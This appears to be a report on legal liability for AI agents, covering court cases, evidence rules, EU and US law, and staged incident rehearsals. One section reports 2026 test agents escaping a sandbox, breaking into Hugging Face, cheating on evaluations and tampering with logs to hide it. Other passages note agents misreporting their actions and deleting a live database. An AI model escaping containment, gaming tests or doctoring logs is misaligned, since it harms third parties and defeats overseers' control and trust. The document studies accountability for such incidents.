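In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after the trip.

Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, he found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

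Both sides' records mattered. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada relied partly on its contract terms, but that defence failed because the airline didn't produce the relevant ones. Rivers didn't need to find out who at the airline had written, tested or approved the chatbot.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only produced text, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to an agent that makes a payment. The German court that held Google liable for its search summaries took a similar view, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities", in the translation Schneier quotes.

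### Benavides v. Tesla

When two parties contributed to a harm, a court may have to divide the fault between them. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran past a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

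McGee settled. The Benavides family and Angulo went to trial against Tesla, arguing that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

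The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but Tesla said for years that it couldn't find the record. An expert working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything. Nobody can tell how much this affected the jury, but the data let experts reconstruct what the car had detected before the impact, which McGee could not have told them.

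The jury gave the larger share of the blame to McGee, the person most directly involved, though it did not have to. That is easy to defend, because he had admitted taking his eyes off the road. But this case, unlike the criminal one over Uber's test car in Tempe, also covered the company's design choices, because the plaintiffs' claim was about them.

### When a claim reaches a person

The double-charged customers could also sue Rosa. An employee is personally liable for her own carelessness even when her employer is also liable. But few claimants sue the employee, because the employer has more money and usually has insurance.

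The employer or its insurer might then try to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver in England reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the company's name. Britain's highest court ruled for the insurer by three votes to two. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or deliberately misbehaved.

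Individuals can also face professional discipline and contempt of court, although the judge in *Lacey v. State Farm* ordered the two law firms to pay and did not penalize the lawyers. Company officers have separate duties.

Criminal law is the main exception to the rule that the company is held responsible first, and people can face more liability for what they do after an incident than for the incident itself. Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief when hackers took the data of 57 million users and drivers in 2016. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. Both charges concerned his response to the hack, so prosecutors did not have to prove that his security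 was poor. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

A supervisor is unlikely to be prosecuted for missing an alert about a billing agent, but may face a serious risk of prosecution for deleting the alert after the police call.

### The 2026 test intrusions

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. No court has yet decided who is liable.

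*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) summarises the disclosures. In early July, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet went through another company's software. On 9 July, the models found a flaw in that software and got out. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took about 17,000 actions there. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not say until some days later that its models had carried it out.

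Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, he said, and about 700 took part in the break-in, which grew out of a larger effort to cheat on the tests. The agents then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs.

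OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It found that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

#### Why hacking law fits badly

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the reports on OpenAI's intrusion would read like an indictment containing a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

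But the Act depends on what a person intended. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that, at the time of the access, the defendant was "aware of the facts" that made it unauthorised. According to Johnson, no human at the companies directed or suggested the break-ins. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not rely on the Act as it stands for these cases. Alston & Bird (2026) and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also see a difficulty in applying a law written for a human who intends to break in.

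Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor might still succeed. One part of the Act covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Switching off safeguards on a model built to find flaws, while leaving it connected to the outside world, could look reckless. They cite Robert Morris, the student whose self-copying program spread across American computers in 1988 without further instructions from him. They also cite a 2021 case in which a judge let owners sue Porsche over a remote update that unintentionally damaged their cars.

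This argument has a gap because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use, and Porsche meant to send the update. But OpenAI meant its models to attack targets inside a sandbox. A prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that intending those attacks amounts to intending the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to stretch the law's wording a long way.

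Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, offers a better argument about later cases. The first company could say it didn't know its models would do this, but after three or four incidents no company can. Still, a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular agent is about to enter a particular company's server, so repeated incidents are much stronger evidence of carelessness than of intent.

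#### What negligence would ask

In a negligence case, nobody would need to prove that a human wanted the break-in. The question is whether the company took reasonable care. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the test as an inequality in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

```
B < P × L

B = what the precaution costs
P = how much it lowers the chance of harm
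L = how large the harm would be
```

Suppose two engineers could spend a week checking that an agent can't escape from a test network, at a cost of $10,000. Without the check, there is a 2% chance that the agent escapes and does $2 million of damage to a stranger. The expected damage is about $40,000, which is more than the check costs, so skipping it is careless. After another laboratory reports an escape, the engineers might put the chance at 10%, which raises the expected damage to $200,000.

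Courts rarely do this arithmetic with real numbers, but it shows which records matter. They are mostly documents from before the test, and they show who agreed to reduce the safeguards, which barriers they relied on, whether anybody tested the link to the outside software, and who was watching while the agents ran. The record of the agents' 17,000 actions matters less, except as proof of what happened to Hugging Face. It also matters when the decision was made. Anthropic found its intrusions by reviewing old tests, so it may be able to argue that it had no warning from OpenAI's case when it ran them.

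Negligence claims have weaknesses too. American courts often refuse them when someone with no prior relationship to the defendant has lost only money, with no injury or damaged property, and it is unclear how they would classify stolen or altered data. Victims may also not want to sue. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. However, a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. It wants an order, rather than damages, to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

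These incidents also leave open the hardest question about office agents, which is whether the developer or the customer is liable. OpenAI and Anthropic had built the agents and were also running them, so no second company could share the blame. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, points out that in ordinary business both the developer and the customer shape what a model does, and that there are few precedents for deciding which of them pays.

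### What American courts do about missing records

Suppose the customers' lawyers ask for the billing agent's log and the company no longer has it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if the company had a duty to keep the log because it was in a lawsuit or should have expected one, failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't replace it from another source.

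| What happened to the log | What a federal judge can do under the rule |
|---|---|
| The company never kept one | Nothing |
| The company deleted it on schedule, before anyone expected a claim | Nothing |
| The company carelessly let it disappear after it should have expected a claim | If the loss hurts the other side, order whatever is needed to make up for it, such as letting them tell the jury about the missing log |
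| The company let it disappear in order to deprive the other side of it | Tell the jury to assume the log was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company |

Automatic deletion is the most likely way for a deployer to lose evidence it must keep. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them. When app developers sued over its app store, Google left that choice to each employee. In 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had deliberately failed to preserve the chats. In a case brought by the games company Epic, he later told jurors they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic.

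An agent that interferes with its own logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do, creates a new version of this problem. A judge probably wouldn't attribute the agent's aim to the company, so the harshest penalties would not apply. But now that this has happened publicly, a company would struggle to argue that it took reasonable steps if it stored the only copy of a log where the agent could change it.

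Rule 37(e) has a large gap because it doesn't require anyone to create a record. A deployer that logs nothing can't lose anything it had a duty to keep, though other laws may require it to keep a log.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union goes further for some victims. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. If a country is late, its residents generally can't use the directive to sue a private party until national law adopts it.

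The directive deals with missing evidence in steps:

1. The victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. A court can then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence of its own.

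A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging, so this presumption partly fills the gap in the American rule. If the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, a court can presume either or both once the victim shows that they are likely.

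These rights are strong, but they would help almost nobody harmed in the cases described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. A company that paid a forged bill could not claim, nor could PocketOS for its database. The double-charged customers lost only money, so they would have to rely on other law. A family whose photographs an agent deleted might have a claim, as might a patient whose care agent ordered the wrong dose.

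The directive also makes manufacturers and importers liable. It normally doesn't cover a company that only uses an agent, unless the company substantially changes the product. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have given victims similar help in fault-based claims, including claims against deployers. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Whether a deployer gains by keeping less

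A cynical lawyer might advise the pump company to log as little as the law allows. Where a victim has to prove carelessness, a sparse log makes that harder. An American company can also delete most records on a schedule without penalty, as long as nobody expects a lawsuit.

For most deployers this is probably bad advice. Many claims against them, like the demand for a refund, don't require proof of carelessness, so having no log doesn't protect them from these. The company also needs its own copy of the conversation to contest false claims, such as when a customer produces a convincing fake screenshot of the agent promising a 40% discount. And if a developer's update caused the loss, the company needs the log to prove it, or it can't pass the cost on.

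The advice makes more sense for a company whose agents can hurt strangers, because strangers usually have to prove negligence. Such a company may be better off with fewer records of its own decisions, at least until something goes badly wrong and a judge or regulator asks why records are missing. Keeping fewer records may also harm its own staff, as it would harm Wei if the company kept only the thin log.

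Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, along with the risks they weighed, the barriers they relied on and who approved it. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But it can also help prove recklessness. A memo stating that the network link is a known weakness and that fixing it would delay the test by a week is about the best evidence a plaintiff could find. The advice is good for a company that makes reasonable decisions, and a company that is afraid to record its reasons should perhaps reconsider the decision.

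### Where American law stands on "the AI did it"

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue that they didn't cause it, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The law therefore removes one defense and leaves the plaintiff to prove everything else. If the purchasing agent sends a thief money owed to a genuine supplier, the pump company can't tell a California court that the agent acted by itself. The company can still argue that it took every reasonable precaution, or that the developer's update was to blame. AB 316 treats developers and users alike and doesn't divide the loss between them, so a lawyer quoted by Rutherford (2026) oversimplifies in saying that existing law already makes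 the deployer pay.

Federal officials have made a similar point in speeches. On 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to people describing AI tools as though they were human. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Ferguson claimed audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what somebody had told them to do. That is partly true of OpenAI's agents, which were told to hack, though nobody told them to hack Hugging Face.

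The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites reports that it has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's remark in a speech that "audit trails tell the real story" creates a national logging standard in practice, but Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision backs the speech. In 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he didn't think a company was liable merely for offering a tool that others could misuse. He seems to think companies are responsible for what they direct, know about or control, which is difficult to apply to the escaped agent because nobody directed it.

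The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during a test, the president's new AI task force warned companies to report incidents at once and repair the harm, but didn't say what would happen if they failed to. States are acting separately, and Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under its consumer protection laws.

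This policy depends on existing law being good enough, and Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that it isn't. In an interview quoted by Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". Moffatt and Benavides show that current law can hold a company liable when it has misled a customer or when someone has died. The gap Weil describes mainly affects strangers who lose money or data to a company that can't be shown to have been careless.

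### Bills in Congress

Several bills would change what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove.

| Bill | Whom it covers | What would create liability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | Operators of agents | Knowing that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| The same bill | Developers of agents | Lacking reasonable safeguards, when they knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
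| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan, a draft) | Developers | Harm caused by the agent, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Hawley and Durbin) | Makers of AI systems | Harm caused by an AI system, which the bill would class as a product |

The first bill, as described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), would amend the hacking law and carry both criminal and civil liability. Developers' liability would depend on whether anyone should have foreseen the break-in rather than whether anyone intended it, a standard that fits the test intrusions far better. Operators would get more protection because "should have known" isn't enough to make them liable, so the bill could reward them for remaining uninformed.

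Third parties are the people current law serves worst, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act as making it easier for them to sue. The AI LEAD Act, announced in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), would settle whether AI software is a product.

Other bills would affect liability indirectly. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST publish guidance on securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Judges often look at published standards when deciding what reasonable care requires, so even voluntary guidance could matter in court. DW reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. This might close much of the gap in Rule 37(e) for the companies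 the act covers.

It is hard to say which of these could pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws, which might include AB 316, depending on the draft's wording.

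### Negligence, strict liability or a new crime

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and scrambles a dental clinic's records, which costs the clinic $80,000. People who want to reform the law disagree with people who don't about what the clinic should have to prove.

Under ordinary negligence, the clinic would have to prove that the developer was careless. The best argument for keeping this rule is that it gives developers a reason to take care, since one that checked its network, watched its agents and stopped them within a minute would owe nothing. Judges can also adapt the standard as the technology changes, without waiting for Congress. But the clinic can't see inside the developer's network, and it might spend more than $80,000 on lawyers and experts before learning what precautions the developer took. Ohm thinks existing law may well cover such incidents, but he expects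 years of confusing decisions and would rather have a statute.

Under strict liability, the clinic would only have to prove that the developer's agent did the damage. Slabe describes Weil's argument that building the most advanced AI should be treated like keeping wild animals, where the owner pays for any harm, however secure the cage was. The rule's main advantage is that it makes the developer take into account risks that nobody knows how to prevent, and perhaps run fewer dangerous tests. It also removes the incentive to avoid recording precautions, because precautions no longer decide the case. But the clinic would still need some record linking the damage to the agent, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure didn't know that anyone had broken in.

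The objection to strict liability is that a careful developer pays as much per accident as a careless one, and some useful work may become too expensive. Ohm would limit strict liability to agents that injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, so the clinic's case would still fall under negligence.

Slabe wants a new corporate crime, modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not need to find a human with a guilty mind, and the company, which already holds the evidence, would have to produce it. Unlike an award of damages, a conviction would also condemn the conduct publicly and allow a court to order the company to withdraw a model or rebuild its safety programme.

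A rival proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI as the company's employee, so that its acts count as the company's own. Slabe objects that this ignores how careful the company was. Courts would also have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful acts, which could be hard to prove.

Uncomfortably, a company could be convicted of Slabe's offence because it failed to prove its innocence. He answers that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about. Experience with Britain's similar bribery offence is less reassuring for small companies. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, discovered that a manager had paid bribes, reported it to the police and cooperated. Prosecutors still charged the firm, which had stopped trading by then. It argued that its policies were adequate for its size, but it had little evidence that staff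 had been trained in them, and a jury convicted it in 2018.

Strict liability looks best for the clinic, because it is the only one of the three that reliably gets the clinic its money. The case for it is weaker when a pump company uses an ordinary purchasing agent, because the risks are familiar and a court can judge the precautions fairly easily. A crime like Slabe's makes most sense for a developer that carried on despite clear warnings, and a British-style defence would then depend on whether the developer can show that people actually used its safeguards.

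## Rehearsing an incident before launch

Skansen had policies but little proof that its staff knew them. Similarly, a deployer's allocation table, log and stop control for its agents may look complete until somebody needs them. The deployer can check for gaps before launch by staging a harmful act in a test copy of the system. Someone who didn't build the system then uses only the records to determine who was responsible.

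### How to stage an incident

1. Write a script for the incident, including any decisions made months earlier, and seal a note saying who did what.
2. Build a test copy of the system, with an imaginary bank and a mail server that can't reach anyone.
3. Run the incident, then run a control that differs only in lacking the supposed cause.
4. Give an outsider the records that the company would have after a real incident.
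5. Compare the outsider's answer with the sealed note, fix what went wrong, and stage a different incident.

The people in the test follow the script, because the aim is to test the records and not to catch anyone out.

The control shows whether the supposed cause matters. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents with controls in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). In one incident, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version, running the software's tests wiped the live data, while in the control the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the data in about half the runs of the rebuilt incident and in none of the 15 control runs.

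Agents can act differently each time, so the harmful act may not happen in the first run. Across the rebuilt incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Even 15 harmless runs are compatible with a true rate of about 20%. To test the records, an engineer can send the harmful command from the agent's account and say so in the sealed note. An ordinary program should then check the imaginary bank balance to see whether harm occurred, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

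Most of the staged incidents should be accidents. Of the 72 incidents in the collection that did real harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the agent had missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. To test whether an agent can be stopped, Surapani and colleagues suggest a scenario in which a user gives it an hour's access to a database and cancels after 45 minutes, and the agent tries again at minute 50. They also want tests to count how often the system refuses legitimate work, since a system that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

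The reviewer should have only the access they would have after a real incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a deployer can usually reach the logs, instructions and tool calls, but not the model's internals or training data. An outside regulator may see only the system's inputs and outputs. The pump company's reviewer should therefore get from the developer only what the contract guarantees.

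A correct answer doesn't show that the records are good, because the reviewer may have guessed it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two AI models to read logs of 64 simulated banking actions and work out which document the agent had cited. In 28 cases the researchers had held back the table linking citations to documents, so the only justified answer was "cannot tell". One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, named a document in 26 of those cases and was correct in 22. The study didn't test people, but anyone who works at the pump company could probably guess, without checking the records, that Sofia set the agent's permissions. The reviewer should have to point to the record that supports each finding, and should get credit for a justified "cannot tell".

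The reviewer should also say how the agent came to act. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists four possible answers: the user directly instructed it, the agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction, the agent acted on its own initiative, or the evidence is inconclusive.

### The forged bill under two designs

Suppose the pump company stages the $48,000 payment twice, with the same people and two different designs.

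| Feature | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Three agents share one account | Each agent has its own account, and its token names the employee |
| Approval | Marta answers a prompt for every action, about 180 a day | Marta approves one plan each morning |
| Log | Time, amount, account and click | Requests, limits, who changed them and why, and what approvers saw |
| Handoffs | Each agent summarises the task for the next | A fixed record travels with the task |
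| Stop control | Disabling the shared account, which also stops payroll | Priya can stop this agent alone, and the bank holds payments for two hours |

Both runs use the original story, including the report of three new suppliers that Priya, as the supervisor, opened ten days before. The script adds a warning from Sofia. When Ines asked her to let the purchasing agent add suppliers and pay late bills the same day, Sofia said that a forged bill could get through, and Ines told her to go ahead. The script also has the forged bill arrive after lunch.

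Under the first design, Marta gets one prompt to add the supplier and another to pay it, and says yes to both.

| Person | Duty | Control | Knowledge | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the employee | To give the agent proper tasks | Almost none after her request | She never saw the bill | The log leaves her out |
| Marta, the approver | To check every prompt | Slight, with 180 prompts a day | She saw a name and an amount | Two timestamped clicks |
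| Sofia, the engineer | To set safe permissions | Some, though Ines decided | She saw the danger and warned Ines | None, because she warned Ines by phone |
| Priya, the supervisor | Vague, because nobody gave her the job in writing | She could stop the agent only by stopping payroll too | She had seen the three earlier suppliers | The log doesn't show that she opened the report |

The reviewer names Marta because hers is the only personal name in the log. Naming her is mostly unfair, because Anthropic's approval study suggests few people would catch a dangerous request among so many prompts.

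Under the second design, the forged bill arrives after Marta has approved the plan, and the exception for late bills lets the agent pay without asking her. At 14:05, Priya gets an alert that the agent has added a supplier and is paying it $48,000 without a matching order. She opens the alert at 14:20 but does nothing, and the bank releases the money at 16:05.

| Person | Duty | Control | Knowledge | Proof |
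|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the employee | To give the agent proper tasks | Almost none after her request | She never saw the bill | Her exact words, which clear her |
| Marta, the approver | To check the plan | Real control over the plan, none over late bills | She never saw the bill | A copy of the plan, which clears her |
| Sofia, the engineer | To set safe permissions and warn of risks | Some, though Ines decided | She saw the danger | Her written warning and Ines's reply |
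| Priya, the supervisor | To watch the agent and stop it | A working stop control and 105 minutes | A clear alert | The time she opened it |

The reviewer now names Ines first because she had the authority to refuse the exception, read a specific warning and accepted the risk. Priya is second, and blaming her seems fair unless she has a good explanation, such as another emergency that afternoon. Sofia should explain why she made the change, but she has a good answer.

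The second design is worse in one respect, because Marta never saw the payment and so couldn't stop it. If the bill had arrived in the morning, the plan would have listed it as a bill without an order, and she could have crossed it out. The rehearsal therefore also revealed that the exception for late bills needs fixing.

### Twenty staged actions and what they cost

A single staged incident may happen to suit one design, so the company should stage more than one. The figures below are invented for illustration and are based on 20 staged actions and ten company rules.

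| Result | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Right person, with a record to support it | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right person, but only a guess | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Justified "cannot tell" | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Wrong person | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Rules that the records can check | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reviewer's time per action | 6 hours | 45 minutes |

A reviewer who counted only correct names would give the first design 9 out of 20, almost double the score its records support. Twenty actions also give only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample, a score of 16 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

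The costs are invented too. The second design takes an engineer three weeks to set up, at a cost of $12,000. Priya spends ten hours a month watching the agent, and other staff spend two hours on permissions and logs. Marta saves five hours a month, because reading one plan takes her less time than answering 180 prompts a day. Overall, the design adds seven hours of work a month, or about $5,000 a year at $60 an hour. Over ten years, the company would spend about $62,000, including setup, so the design pays for itself if it prevents two forged payments of this size. Faster inquiries add little, since each saves only about $300 of the reviewer's time. Some suppliers will also get their money a day late because of the bank's two-hour hold.

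A firm whose agent makes only small payments could reasonably keep the first design and accept the losses, as long as it doesn't blame Marta for them.

Staff time is the main expense of the rehearsal itself. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to build their replicas for $3.28 each, and running them on a new model cost between 54 cents and $47. To review 20 actions, the pump company's reviewer would need 120 hours under the first design and 15 under the second. It would make sense to start with five actions and stop to make repairs if the reviewer can't trace any of them.

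A very small firm might only manage a tabletop exercise, in which a group talks through a scenario. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes these as much lighter than technical exercises and suitable for people in less technical jobs. The group could discover that nobody knows who may stop the agent, but they would need to look at a real log to discover that it leaves out the supplier's name.

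### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a short form, the Auditability Card, on which the makers of an agent system would disclose what its records can show. It has six questions, five of them matching the paper's conditions for an auditable agent. The pump company might answer them like this:

| Question | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Payments and new suppliers, with few details | Every tool call, with its details |
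| Which phases of the work does it cover? | Approvals | Requests, blocked attempts, handoffs and approvals |
| Which rules can a machine check? | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| What responsibility chain is available? | From the shared account to the approver | From the agent to the employee, plus whoever set the limits |
| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing | Linked fingerprints, with a copy at another firm |
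| What happens if logs go missing? | Nobody knows | The bank and the mail server hold separate records |

Nian and colleagues fill in a partial card for their own tool-call checker and disclose that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs. They want research papers and benchmarks to include the card, agent frameworks to generate part of it automatically, and marketplaces for agent add-ons to require similar information.

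A company can fill in a card without testing anything, so each answer should come from the rehearsal. Surapani and colleagues likewise require a log excerpt or test result to back every answer in their own eight-question checklist. One of their questions is whether any two tools that are harmless separately would disclose too much together. They think most deployments lack a satisfactory answer.

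*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the deployer seal and publish a statement before launch saying which questions its records will be able to answer. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that the company never planned to keep from evidence that has disappeared. Naming a responsible party would require the strongest evidence, including independent records from separately controlled systems, and later work could not make up for records that nobody arranged to keep. Nobody has yet built the full design, but a company could sign and date its statement today.

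### Whether rehearsals work

No study has measured whether rehearsing an agent incident leads to fairer blame after a real one. The nearest evidence comes from emergency exercises. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each staged two disasters at least four months apart. Staff completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. Three of the pharmacies wrote their first disaster plan after the first exercise. The study had no comparison group, and doing better in a second exercise doesn't prove that staff would do better in a real disaster.

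The wider research offers little evidence on how well exercises work. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, found that most published tabletop exercises did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concludes that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing exercises are effective.

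In a simulator experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a predictable order, and ten others practised with varied surprises. The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify the failures during training but did better in a later surprise test. The pump company should therefore vary its staged incidents and not tell the builders which ones are coming. Otherwise, the builders may improve only the logs for the forged bill.

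An exercise can also find a problem that nobody then fixes. In May 2016, an exercise in Manchester included a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, the exercise overwhelmed the force duty officer, who had to coordinate the early police response, and an inspector separately warned the force about the same risk that year. In May 2017, a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The force duty officer during the attack told the public inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chair, John Saunders, found that he "simply had too much to do", The Independent reported. Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on findings from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on him.

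The company should give a named person a deadline to fix each fault found in a rehearsal, and should delay the launch if the fault is serious. If it launches anyway, the rehearsal results prove that it knew about the fault.

### Warning signs

In Manchester, the exercise and the real attack both overloaded the person in the same job. In a rehearsal of blame, a similar warning sign is that the same junior person is blamed for every staged incident. If all six wrong answers under the first design in the invented results had named Marta, the sealed notes would show that other people had made the decisions that mattered, so the fault would lie in the records or in how the company divided the work. If the notes also name her every time, the company may have staged only incidents in which the approver made those decisions.

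Another bad sign is that the reviewer needs the builders' help. If a log entry reads `mode=2` and only Sofia knows it means "skip the approval", Sofia has to interpret evidence about her own decision. Even if she is honest, the reviewer depends on her much as the subpostmasters in the Horizon case depended on Fujitsu. She may also have left the company by the time of a real incident. The reviewer should write down every question the records couldn't answer, and the builders should add the answers to the records instead of giving them in conversation.

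Finally, a record may exist that the company can't open or can't get quickly. The only person with the key to an encrypted archive may have resigned, or the developer may hold the log and take thirty days to reply. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard way for AI providers to disclose such evidence. The reviewer has to request the record, time its arrival, and read an entry aloud, because asking whether the company keeps a log won't expose this problem.
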